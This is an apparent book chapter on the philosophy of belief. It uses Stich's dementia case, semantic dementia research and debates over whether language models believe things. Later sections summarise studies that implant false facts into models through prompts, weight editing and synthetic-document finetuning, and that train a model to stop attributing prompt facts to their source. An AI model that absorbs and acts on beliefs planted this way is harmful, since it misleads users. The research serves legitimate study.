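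A survey could distinguish between these explanations. In one version, Mrs. T would say that McKinley was assassinated and then lay a place for him at dinner, without being asked what "assassinated" means. In another, she would admit that she has forgotten what dying is. If the rule is right, most people should say that the first Mrs. T believes he was assassinated, even though she lays a place for him. The second version would show whether admitted ignorance can override a sincere assertion. I can only guess at the result, but Stich's poll at least suggests that it can.

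### A disease that takes away meanings

Stich's Mrs. T forgets what things are but keeps her ability to reason. Clinicians had already met patients rather like her. In *The selective impairment of semantic memory* (1975), the British neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three people with slowly progressing brain disease who no longer knew what many common words and pictures stood for. One of them, A.B., could explain that "supplication" means making a serious request for help, but answered "I've forgotten" when asked about "hay" and "needle".

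Psychologists distinguish *semantic memory*, general knowledge such as what hay is, from *episodic memory*, memory of events one has lived through. Warrington's patients had lost much of their semantic memory. In 1989 Julie Snowden and her colleagues in Manchester named the condition *semantic dementia*. It destroys the front ends of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. In the early years patients speak fluently and grammatically, find their way around, and remember what they did yesterday, but they may stop mid-conversation to ask what a common word means.

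People with semantic dementia do badly on a test called Pyramids and Palm Trees, in which they look at a picture of a pyramid and decide whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with it. They don't have to say or read a word. The illness can therefore damage someone's grasp of what a thing is, as well as her memory of its name.

So Stich's supposition of a fairly pure loss of knowledge is less artificial than it looks. Many of these patients still do well at shape puzzles and arithmetic. But the reasoning that matters for Stich's argument is reasoning about death, and it is much harder to show that this is intact in someone who no longer knows what death is.

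### Which knowledge goes first

Warrington asked her patients general and specific questions about the same things. They could often say whether something was an animal when they couldn't say whether it was foreign or bigger than a cat. Later studies also found that patients lost specific knowledge before general knowledge as the disease advanced. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, showed a patient, J.L., the same pictures every six months. He called the ostrich a swan the first time, then a bird, then a cat, and finally an animal.

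An assassination is a kind of killing, and a killing is a way of making someone die, much as an ostrich is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. If Mrs. T had been like J.L., she would have lost "assassinated" first. She might have said that somebody killed McKinley, later that he died, and near the end that something bad happened to him. Nobody would find this puzzling, because her beliefs would become vaguer at each stage and her words would match her beliefs. Stich's Mrs. T instead keeps the rare, specific word and loses the common, general one needed to explain it.

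Her feelings about the assassination might account for this. Snowden, Griffiths and Neary (1994) found in *Semantic dementia* that patients understood the names of people and places in their own lives better than other names. One woman could recognise her own household objects but not someone else's of the same kind. The assassination deeply shocked Mrs. T in 1901, and she told the story for decades, so she was more likely to retain this sentence than any other she knew about presidents.

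But Snowden's patients kept more than the words themselves. A woman who recognises her own kettle can make tea with it. By analogy, one would expect Mrs. T to remember where she was when she heard the news, or how upset everybody had been. Stich doesn't say whether anyone asked her. If she did remember people weeping, her sentence would still be connected to something in the world, and the case that she believed it would be much stronger.

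The timing doesn't fit semantic dementia either. Mrs. T forgot recent things first and kept the distant past for longer, as is typical of Alzheimer's disease. People with semantic dementia tend to remember the last few years better than their youth, as Graham and Hodges reported in 1997. Nobody can diagnose the real Mrs. T from a few remembered remarks, but Stich's version of her seems to combine the timing of Alzheimer's with the loss of meaning typical of semantic dementia. People with advanced Alzheimer's lose general knowledge as well, but by then their attention and reasoning have usually suffered too.

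More recent work suggests that a person could also lose part of a concept like death and keep the rest. In *Right temporal degeneration and socioemotional semantics*, Younes and colleagues (2022) studied patients in whom the disease had mainly damaged the right temporal lobe. These patients tended to lose their knowledge of particular people and their understanding of other people's feelings. One can imagine such a patient agreeing that dead people don't come back but having no idea why a death would upset anybody. Neither the surveys nor Stich's dialogue would help us decide whether she grasps the concept of death.

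### Lost knowledge and knowledge out of reach

Stich stipulates that the illness erased Mrs. T's other beliefs. With a real patient, someone would have to find out whether the patient had lost the knowledge or just couldn't retrieve it, like a name on the tip of the tongue.

Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed ways to tell whether a patient has lost knowledge or just can't always reach it in *Semantic access dyslexia* (1979), and clinicians have added to them since. The simplest is to test the same words twice. Suppose a patient fails on 40 words out of 100 on Monday, and on 40 again on Thursday. If she fails at random because she can't always reach what she knows, she should fail on only about 16 of the words both days (40 per cent of 40). If the knowledge is gone, she should fail on nearly the same 40 each time. Hints also help, since hearing the first sound of a word can help her retrieve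 a name she still knows, but not one she has lost.

Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006) compared people with semantic dementia and people who had trouble with meanings after a stroke. Those with semantic dementia failed on the same items from one test to the next, and hints helped them little. The stroke patients were less consistent, and hints often helped. This suggests that the people with semantic dementia had lost knowledge, while the stroke patients had trouble using it.

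The tests aren't conclusive. A rare word is hard to retrieve on every attempt, so a patient might fail on it consistently even if she still knew it. Rapp and Caramazza objected in 1993 that no theory of how the brain stores meanings was detailed enough to predict the effects of either kind of damage. They also argued that patients often show a mixture of the two patterns.

Mrs. T's remark "I used to know all that, but I just don't remember now" shows that she remembers having known, but not whether she had lost the knowledge permanently or was temporarily unable to recall it. To find out, a clinician would have tested her again on another day, asked her to choose between "he died" and "he got better", and perhaps shown her a dead bird. If she had looked at the bird and said "Oh, of course, he's dead", she would have had the knowledge throughout the conversation, and her statement that McKinley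 was assassinated would still have been accompanied by the related beliefs she used to have.

That possibility affects how to interpret Stich's poll. If the people he asked were thinking of an ordinary old woman with a failing memory, they may have judged her by what she could use at the time, without assuming that her beliefs about death had been erased. Kate's exam offers some evidence that the difference can affect people's answers. As Buckwalter and colleagues recount, David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer asked again whether Kate believed that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but explained that they meant whether she still held the information in her mind, even if she couldn't get at it. About 60 per cent said that she both knew and believed it. With the ordinary question, more than half had said that she knew it but didn't believe it.

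The same could be done for Mrs. T with two stories that share her last conversation word for word. In one, a later examination shows that the illness had destroyed everything she knew about death. In the other, she wakes the next morning and remembers it all. If people said she lacked the belief only in the first story, their judgment would depend on what was stored in her head, as Stich assumed. If they said she lacked it in both, their judgment would depend on what she could do with her sentence when questioned, and Stich's explanation in terms of missing beliefs would need revising.

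## Whether language models are in Mrs. T's position

Mrs. T's ignorance became apparent only because someone kept asking her questions. A language model would easily answer the same questions, saying that McKinley is dead, that an assassination is the killing of a prominent person, usually for political reasons, and that dying is the end of life. People who deny that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated, on the grounds that she can't answer such questions, need some other reason to deny that a model believes it.

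The program itself predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that it splits a passage into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists go through many layers of calculation, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. After "McKinley was shot in", "Buffalo" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. During training it predicts how real passages continue, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the program slightly to make the actual next token more probable. People then rate the program's answers, and further adjustments favour the kind they like. Most of what people have written about McKinley's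 death is true, so the most likely continuation of a sentence about it is usually true too.

Mrs. T has only one isolated sentence, whereas a model can supply as much of the surrounding knowledge as it is asked for. The usual objection is that models lack *grounding*, a connection between words and the things they are about that doesn't run only through other words. A model that learned from text alone can explain "assassination" with "kill" and "die", but it can explain those only with more words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the "representational merry-go-round" (quoted in Cappelen and Dever 2025, *Going Whole Hog*).

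Nobody makes this complaint about Mrs. T, who lived through 1901 and had presumably seen dead animals, if not dead people. So one could think that she lacks the belief and a model has it, or the reverse. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about models to deep disagreements about language and cognition. The five views of Mrs. T disagree about the same things, and on each view, whether a model has the belief depends on a different fact about the model.

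### Inferences between sentences

A molecularist would ask whether a model makes the few essential connections, such as the one between assassination and death. If you tell a model that a senator was assassinated last night and ask whether he will vote tomorrow, it will say he won't. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, see little difficulty for models here, because models learn connections between words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill went further in 2022. They held, according to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024), that meanings consist in relations among concepts, so a model can use a word meaningfully without having perceived what it stands for.

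This assumes that connections among words are enough. Suppose the tourist who memorised a Hungarian sentence about the post office also memorises a Hungarian dictionary and rules for getting from one Hungarian sentence to another. She can now answer Hungarian questions about opening hours, but she still sets off for the post office at five. John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) is a similar case, in which a man produces Chinese answers by looking them up. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

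But the tourist plans her day in another language, and her Hungarian sentences don't affect those plans. Nobody has shown that a model's planning is similarly unaffected by its sentences. If it manages someone's calendar, the sentence "The post office closes at four" can lead it to schedule the errand for three. A molecularist might still require more for certain concepts, as Sellars did in holding that anyone who has the concept of green must be able to recognise green things by looking. Assassination doesn't seem to be that sort of concept, though death might be.

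### Similarity to us

On Stich's theory, the answer depends on who is asking and why. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he holds that crediting anyone with a belief presupposes a mind organized so that perception supplies beliefs, inference adds to them, and beliefs and desires together produce action. A text-only chatbot has no obvious counterpart to perception, and it is unclear whether it has desires. But Stich requires only a rough similarity to this organization before other similarities are considered, and a model's sentences about McKinley are connected to one another and to other sentences much as ours are. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's account of 1901 will naturally say that it knows McKinley was assassinated, but someone wondering whether it appreciates why the news shocked Mrs. T may not.

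In 1983, Stich discussed John Haugeland's argument that the computer simulations of the time didn't really understand the texts they answered questions about, because they had no concern about who they were "as some sort of enduring whole". Stich thinks Haugeland at least tempts us to agree, and he attributes the temptation to context. Haugeland points out an undeniable difference between the computer's state and ours, then concentrates on embarrassment, guilt and threats to a person's self-image, where that difference matters most.

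On this reading, Haugeland hasn't found a general requirement for belief. His point has some force when the text is about shame, although a current model can explain why a humiliated man leaves the room. It has much less force when the question is what happened to McKinley. Mrs. T remarks that she used to know all that, so she still has a sense of herself as someone with a past, but this doesn't help her understand "assassinated".

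### Causal links to things

For Fodor, a thinker needs the right causal connection to assassinations, whatever else she believes, so a lack of grounding would matter most on his view. The best-known argument that models lack grounding comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). In their story, which Cappelen and Dever quote, a very intelligent octopus listens in on two English speakers exchanging messages through an underwater cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It has never seen the things they talk about, so if it were shown a kettle and a hammer, it couldn't tell which one the speakers call a kettle. As Lederman and Mahowald explain, Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and they argue that a system can't learn this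 relation without perceptual contact with the things speakers have in mind.

The octopus would do well in Mrs. T's last conversation if the two speakers had often discussed McKinley. But if the experimenters marked the buttons with drawings, it would do as badly as she would. Mrs. T wouldn't understand a drawing of the shooting because she has forgotten what shooting does to people. The octopus can produce many messages about shooting but has never matched a message to a picture. Many current models could choose the right drawing because developers now train them on images as well as text. So the octopus is a good comparison only for a model trained only on text.

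Cappelen and Dever object that requiring speakers to be able to pick out the things they refer to is absurdly strict, even for people. Someone can be entirely wrong about who Gödel was and still use "Gödel" to refer to him. They also argue that text provides the causal connection that Bender and Koller think is missing. Plato is dead, and most people will never visit the Tianzi mountains in China, but we can talk about both because other people's words connect us to them. A model trained on the written record has connections of this kind to a great deal of human history.

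It is harder to say whether these are the right kind of connections. Fodor thinks that foxes at dusk can make us think "cat" only because cats do. Assassinations affect a text-only model only because people write about them, and the same writing would affect it in the same way if all the reports were invented. By Fodor's test, the model's state may be about the words rather than assassinations. But a newspaper reader who has never witnessed an assassination is still thinking about assassinations, not the words on the page. One difference between her and the model is that she can reach the same thought from a headline, a photograph or a friend's account. A model can also reach it in many ways, including from descriptions that never use the word "assassination" and from reports in dozens of languages, but for a text-only model all of these consist of words.

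### Membership of a linguistic community

A social externalist can ask instead whether the model shares our language. Mandelkern and Linzen start with ants at a picnic that happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants haven't said anything. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. It can't be that he knows about Peano, because all he has ever read about him is that one false sentence.

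The words in a model's training text have the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends largely on whether it belongs to our linguistic community, a question they leave open. Models converse in ordinary ways, which counts in favour of their belonging. But perhaps a speaker must also *intend* to use a word as the community does. If so, the intention can't be very sophisticated, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference. Still, a model might lack even a simple intention.

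They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and can communicate only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he had joined our community, despite his isolation. But the fact that he is human and presumably wants to get out may influence them more than his command of English does.

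*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that Luke's example shows only that reference doesn't require knowledge. Reference could still require intentions, because a person can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. Mrs. T would meet that requirement, since she seems to mean by "assassinated" whatever other people mean by it.

Lederman and Mahowald reply to this sort of doubt by arguing that writing can have meaning even if nobody intended anything in producing it. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the copied name comes from the biographer's use of it. They call this *derivative* meaning, and consider whether a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written without having any beliefs.

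One difficulty for this idea is that models write sentences nobody has written before. A program that picked single words at random from a library would produce meaningful words but not meaningful sentences, even if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think models are different, since their sentences make sense only because the training text did. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish, so a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old ones.

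New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and whose enemies had her executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could get its reference from the model's creators, the people who rated the model's answers, the user or the reader, and they find problems with each suggestion. For example, the user's intentions can't be essential, because the model would give the same answer if a random process had produced the request.

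It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who finds this view somewhat plausible should become more confident that models have beliefs, not that the view is correct.

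The fact that a model's words refer to McKinley does not show that it believes he was assassinated. A photocopied biography also refers to him, but the photocopier has no beliefs. An externalist who denies that Mrs. T has the belief does so because she understands too little, and in conversation a model seems to understand far more. Interpretationism distinguishes Mrs. T from a model for a similar reason. Attributing the belief to her lets us predict little except that she will repeat her sentence, while attributing it to a model lets us predict its answers to hundreds of questions.

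### Accepting sentences, or only predicting them

On the metalinguistic view, Mrs. T merely accepts her sentence, and would probably be lost if someone reworded it. A model can handle most rewordings, so the better reason to think that it merely accepts sentences is that it was trained only on words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and finds the question tricky. He thinks that models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that using a language whose words already have meanings helps them do so.

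A model might do even worse than Mrs. T here, because she at least takes her sentence to be true. A model may represent only which words are likely to come next, and in a fairy tale the most likely next words are usually false. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a similar objection in "Talking about Large Language Models" (2022), in a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences.

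Herrmann and Levinstein answer that what a system is trained to achieve doesn't settle how it achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet we form many true beliefs. Tracking the truth could help a model in the same way, since it is easier to predict the rest of an encyclopaedia article if one has the facts. This shows that a model trained to predict text could have beliefs, but not that any model does.

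### The case for crediting models with a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever think that we can find out what models believe in the way we find out what people believe, by talking to them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the name *inflationism* for any view that credits models with mental states, and remarks that most people in the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time. Cappelen and Dever instead argue for nearly all of them at once, though they set consciousness aside:

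1. Models understand our questions and answer them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows things believes them.
4. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. So models have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They present these steps as good evidence, not as definitions. If someone accepts that a model called Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer, they reply that exams also treat correct answers as evidence of knowledge. Otherwise, teachers would have no reason to set exams.

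The argument handles Mrs. T's case rather well, because she reliably gives one correct answer about McKinley but can't give the variety of answers that step 2 requires. Step 3 is more doubtful, because Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found that people are more willing to attribute knowledge than belief, and people might treat a language model the same way.

Critics are more likely to reject step 1. Cappelen and Dever reply that people have had billions of conversations with ChatGPT, and they give this far more weight than a few philosophers' reactions to a "weird little story" about an octopus. But someone who heard only Mrs. T's first answer would also have credited her with the belief, then changed their mind after a few more questions. So a natural impression of understanding can be wrong. However, people have asked models far more questions than that, and the answers have often strengthened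 the impression.

Shanahan also objects that nothing has beliefs about our shared world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever point out that many dogmatic people don't revise their beliefs as they should, yet nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs. They also give an example in which a user tells ChatGPT about taking a marble from a bag that holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT is 99.9 per cent confident that the marble is red, but revises its answer when the user says that the marble is small.

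This is a sensible revision, but the model relies on the user's testimony. Shanahan could say that evidence from the world requires more than testimony, such as looking at the marble. Mrs. T can look at marbles, but she also relies on testimony when she learns that McKinley is buried in Ohio. People can have beliefs about the past that depend on testimony, so this objection is stronger against a model's beliefs about the marble than against its beliefs about McKinley.

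### What a belief would look like inside a model

Chalmers, like Herrmann and Levinstein, prefers to examine a system's internal workings. He calls his project *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining how a system works in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He wants a "thought log" that would record, for instance, that a chess program has the goal of winning and judges that moving its queen will achieve it. Finding the concept of war active in a system wouldn't be enough, because it matters whether the system represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

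Chalmers avoids arguing about whether models have minds by allowing for *generalized* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of getting it to 70. A model could easily have such attitudes, and so could Mrs. T. But we would still have to say what the content of the attitude is. Declining to call Mrs. T's state a belief doesn't make it any easier to settle whether it represents that McKinley was assassinated or only that a certain sentence is true.

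Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a language model's internal state to count as belief-like. The state would mark a claim as true or false, and researchers could try to read it with a *probe*, a separate program that takes the model's internal numbers as input. One can also apply these conditions to Mrs. T's stored sentence.

*Accuracy* requires that most of the claims the system marks as true be true, at least on questions where one would expect it to have true beliefs. The sentences Mrs. T still has stored may well all be true, but she can't answer some of the easiest questions, such as whether she has died. She therefore meets the requirement if only her stored sentences count, but not if the questions she can't answer count too.

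*Coherence* requires the marks to be roughly consistent, to extend to combinations of claims, and to stay the same when someone rewords a claim. For example, a system that marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Mrs. T can combine sentences using logic, but she fails to recognise her own claim in other words: she accepts that McKinley was assassinated but does not know whether anyone killed him. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Davidson to support this condition.

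*Uniformity* requires the system to mark truth the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience, since they would otherwise need a new probe for every topic. Mrs. T seems to meet it, because on Stich's account she stores the sentence about McKinley the same way as any other belief.

*Use* requires the system to rely on the state to work out what to do or say. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test with a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter its internal state to mark "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that state. If a surgeon removed Mrs. T's sentence, she would no longer know which button to press. But removing it wouldn't affect whether she expected McKinley at dinner, so she passes the test only in part.

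Mrs. T therefore fails most clearly on coherence. Since Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree, her state would count as somewhat belief-like, which is close to what Stich said. They leave open whether any model has a state that meets the conditions better, and think that attributing beliefs to models wouldn't be very useful if none did.

Meeting all four conditions wouldn't answer the objection about grounding, which Herrmann and Levinstein set aside. In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever hold that what a word is about depends on its relations to the outside world and can't be discovered from a system's internal calculations alone. Chalmers suggests that researchers could also take the surroundings into account, or settle for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Suppose that on Twin Earth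 a different man called McKinley had the same career and death, and people there wrote the same sentences about him. A model trained on those sentences would be identical to ours and would meet the four conditions equally well, but if externalists are right, its beliefs would be about the other man.

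## Experiments on how language models hold the facts they state

A language model's correct answer that McKinley is dead is weak evidence that it connects his death to his assassination, because many documents in its training text state that he is dead and it could have learned the two facts separately. To test whether one fact leads the model to another, experimenters need a fact whose consequences nobody has written down, and the easiest way to get one is to make it up. Researchers give a model a false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and then ask it about things that would be different if the fact were true.

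### Early failures

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements that named a person and then described them, for instance as the composer of a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models usually failed to give the person's name. The researchers called this the *reversal curse* and also found it with facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

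The models had no trouble reversing a statement that was in the prompt, which suggests they weren't in Mrs. T's position of having a sentence they could repeat but not use. They could draw the inference but couldn't recall the stored fact when asked about it in reverse. People who know the alphabet well may have to recite part of it to say which letter comes before Q. A newer model that reasons in writing before it answers can do something similar, by going through film stars and recalling each one's mother.

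Roi Cohen and colleagues reported a more serious gap the same year. If an experimenter changes a model's record of who someone's father is, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. Cohen and colleagues called these consequences *ripple effects* and tested for them on about 5,000 edited facts. Methods that altered the model directly often changed the one answer but not the related ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

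### Three ways to implant a fact

The most thorough experiments of this kind are in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measures *belief depth*, or how closely a fact trained into a model behaves like one it learned in ordinary training. The main experiments used 24 false facts and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the facts were events that could have happened, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others sounded plausible until someone checked the science, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most egregious contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance rather than the square.

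One way to implant a false fact is *prompting*, in which experimenters put the fact into the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. This leaves the model unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 sets of instructions, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective set.

*Mechanistic editing* uses a program to directly change the stored numbers that link a subject to what the model says about it, so that the model says "450°F" instead of "350°F" after words about baking a cake. This is quite close to what Dennett's imaginary scientist did when he wrote into Tom's brain that he has a brother in Cleveland.

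*Synthetic document finetuning* is more like giving the model a misleading education. A language model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers consistent with the false fact. The experimenters then train the model further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

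The synthetic documents draw on a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For mechanistic editing, the experimenters split the same description into single sentences and edited each one into the model.

### Use in distant inferences

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether models use an implanted fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. They asked the model with the cake fact to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget task takes several steps of reasoning, including that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

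Prompting and synthetic documents both passed, except that the most egregious facts did worse in the practical tasks. Some of the effects were on distantly related topics. For example, a model with the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

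Mrs. T would fail this test at the first step, since she can't infer "McKinley is dead" from "McKinley was assassinated". On Stich's theory, the model trained on documents has something much more like an ordinary belief than she does, and the edited model is closer to her. Molecularists should care about the failure only if the missing inferences are essential to the concept. For example, someone can surely believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F without knowing how that affects the maintenance budget.

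The results also seem to support Dennett's claim that a scientist could give Tom a new belief only by giving him many others that fit with it. But the edited models failed even with many supporting sentences. The prompted models, which also had supporting sentences, received the false fact as text and reasoned from it well, so Llama was already able to make the inferences. Editing apparently failed to connect the new sentences with the reasoning that should use them. If so, having the surrounding beliefs isn't enough, although the fault may lie in the editing program rather than in implanting beliefs piecemeal.

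An atomist could say that the edited model has the false belief about cakes but uses it poorly. This is hard to refute, but also hard to support. The edit changed which temperature the model produces after certain words, and on the metalinguistic view it might have changed nothing else.

### Survival under challenge

The next tests challenged the implanted fact. In one, the experimenters told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from it.

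The prompted models often abandoned the fact. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented background. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

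Sperber's theory describes the prompted model rather well. The model holds the false fact only inside a validating context, "my instructions say that...", so once someone casts doubt on the instructions, nothing else supports the fact. The model trained on documents does not hold the fact inside such a context.

Keeping an answer under challenge is weak evidence by itself, though. When the questioner asks Mrs. T one last time what happened to McKinley, she gives the same answer, and argument probably wouldn't change it. She can't see that anything conflicts with her answer, because she no longer knows what it implies. A model could keep its answer for the same reason. The replies that cited supporting details are therefore better evidence, because using a detail in an argument requires seeing how it bears on the question.

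The most egregious false facts were fragile. A model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model resembles Schwitzgebel's Ellen, who endorses a rule about Spanish nouns in some situations and rejects it in others. Schwitzgebel would presumably call the model's state in-between, if he allowed that models have beliefs at all. Stich could say that whether the model believes the law depends on whether one is trying to predict its calculations or its criticisms. The model also resembles Dennett's Tom, who takes back his claim about the brother as soon as a friend asks about it.

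### What the model's internal numbers show

A model might act as if a fact were true while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a program that reads a model's internal numbers. They trained it to tell true statements of general knowledge from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it had replaced as false. Both prompting and synthetic documents did well on this test, again except on the most egregious facts.

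Prompting's success on the probe test is odd, because prompted models often stop asserting the facts they were given when challenged. One explanation is that the probe detects what the model is treating as true for the current text. Such a probe might not distinguish an actor playing a widower from a man whose wife has died.

So Slocum and colleagues tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts that the model already had. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested whether it could classify the remaining one as true or false. If the probes had merely learned to recognise implanted material, they would have misclassified the implanted true facts. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the synthetic-document facts about events after the model's original training data ended,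 and three of the five about earlier events.

The model may still believe a false fact that the probes can pick out. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference. People probably also store startling news differently from the multiplication table, but they believe both.

Belief depth has a more basic limit, because it compares implanted facts with facts the model learned in ordinary training. If the model doesn't believe any of those, it doesn't believe an implanted fact that perfectly resembles them either. Shanahan, who thinks that a bare language model only predicts sequences, could accept all these results unless he also held that predicting words couldn't produce such distant consequences. The results do count against the idea that a model stores its facts as isolated sentences, the way Mrs. T does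 by the end.

### Facts that a model stops attributing to its instructions

With synthetic documents, each new set of facts requires another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed before its document, and then tested the model on facts not used in training.

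An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the fact and didn't mention where the fact came from. The original model succeeded on 9 per cent of simple questions. It often relied on the fact, but it nearly always added that the information came from the prompt. After training on 100 facts, the success rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent.

This is close to the difference between Lisa, who accepts that there are millions of "suns" because her teacher says so, and the traveller who remembers when the Oxford train leaves but has forgotten the railway clerk. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the trained model no longer tracked the source or had just learned not to mention it. They used a tool that translates the model's intermediate calculations into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when the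 original model processed a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model they were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones.

The trained model still gave up the fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on documents about that fact. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the prompt helped somewhat. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this trains the model on almost the same thing they measure, so a high score afterwards may show only that the model has learned not to mention the prompt, rather than that it believes the fact more deeply.

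Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. A holist expects a new belief to affect others, but only those it bears on. Someone who came to believe something false about Roman concrete would not become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. So some of the spread to other beliefs looks like damage from the training rather than inference.

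### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Unlike Mrs. T, a language model can say what an assassination is, but so can a person who has memorized the definition without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

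They start by asking why exams work on people. Let *f* be a person's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example or definition into correct and incorrect, and let *f\** be the right interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore use a small set of questions, called a *keystone*, chosen so that any human *f* that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but not everywhere else.

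Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that could define a concept could also use it. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example under certain constraints, and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They also often misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then answered that it didn't rhyme.

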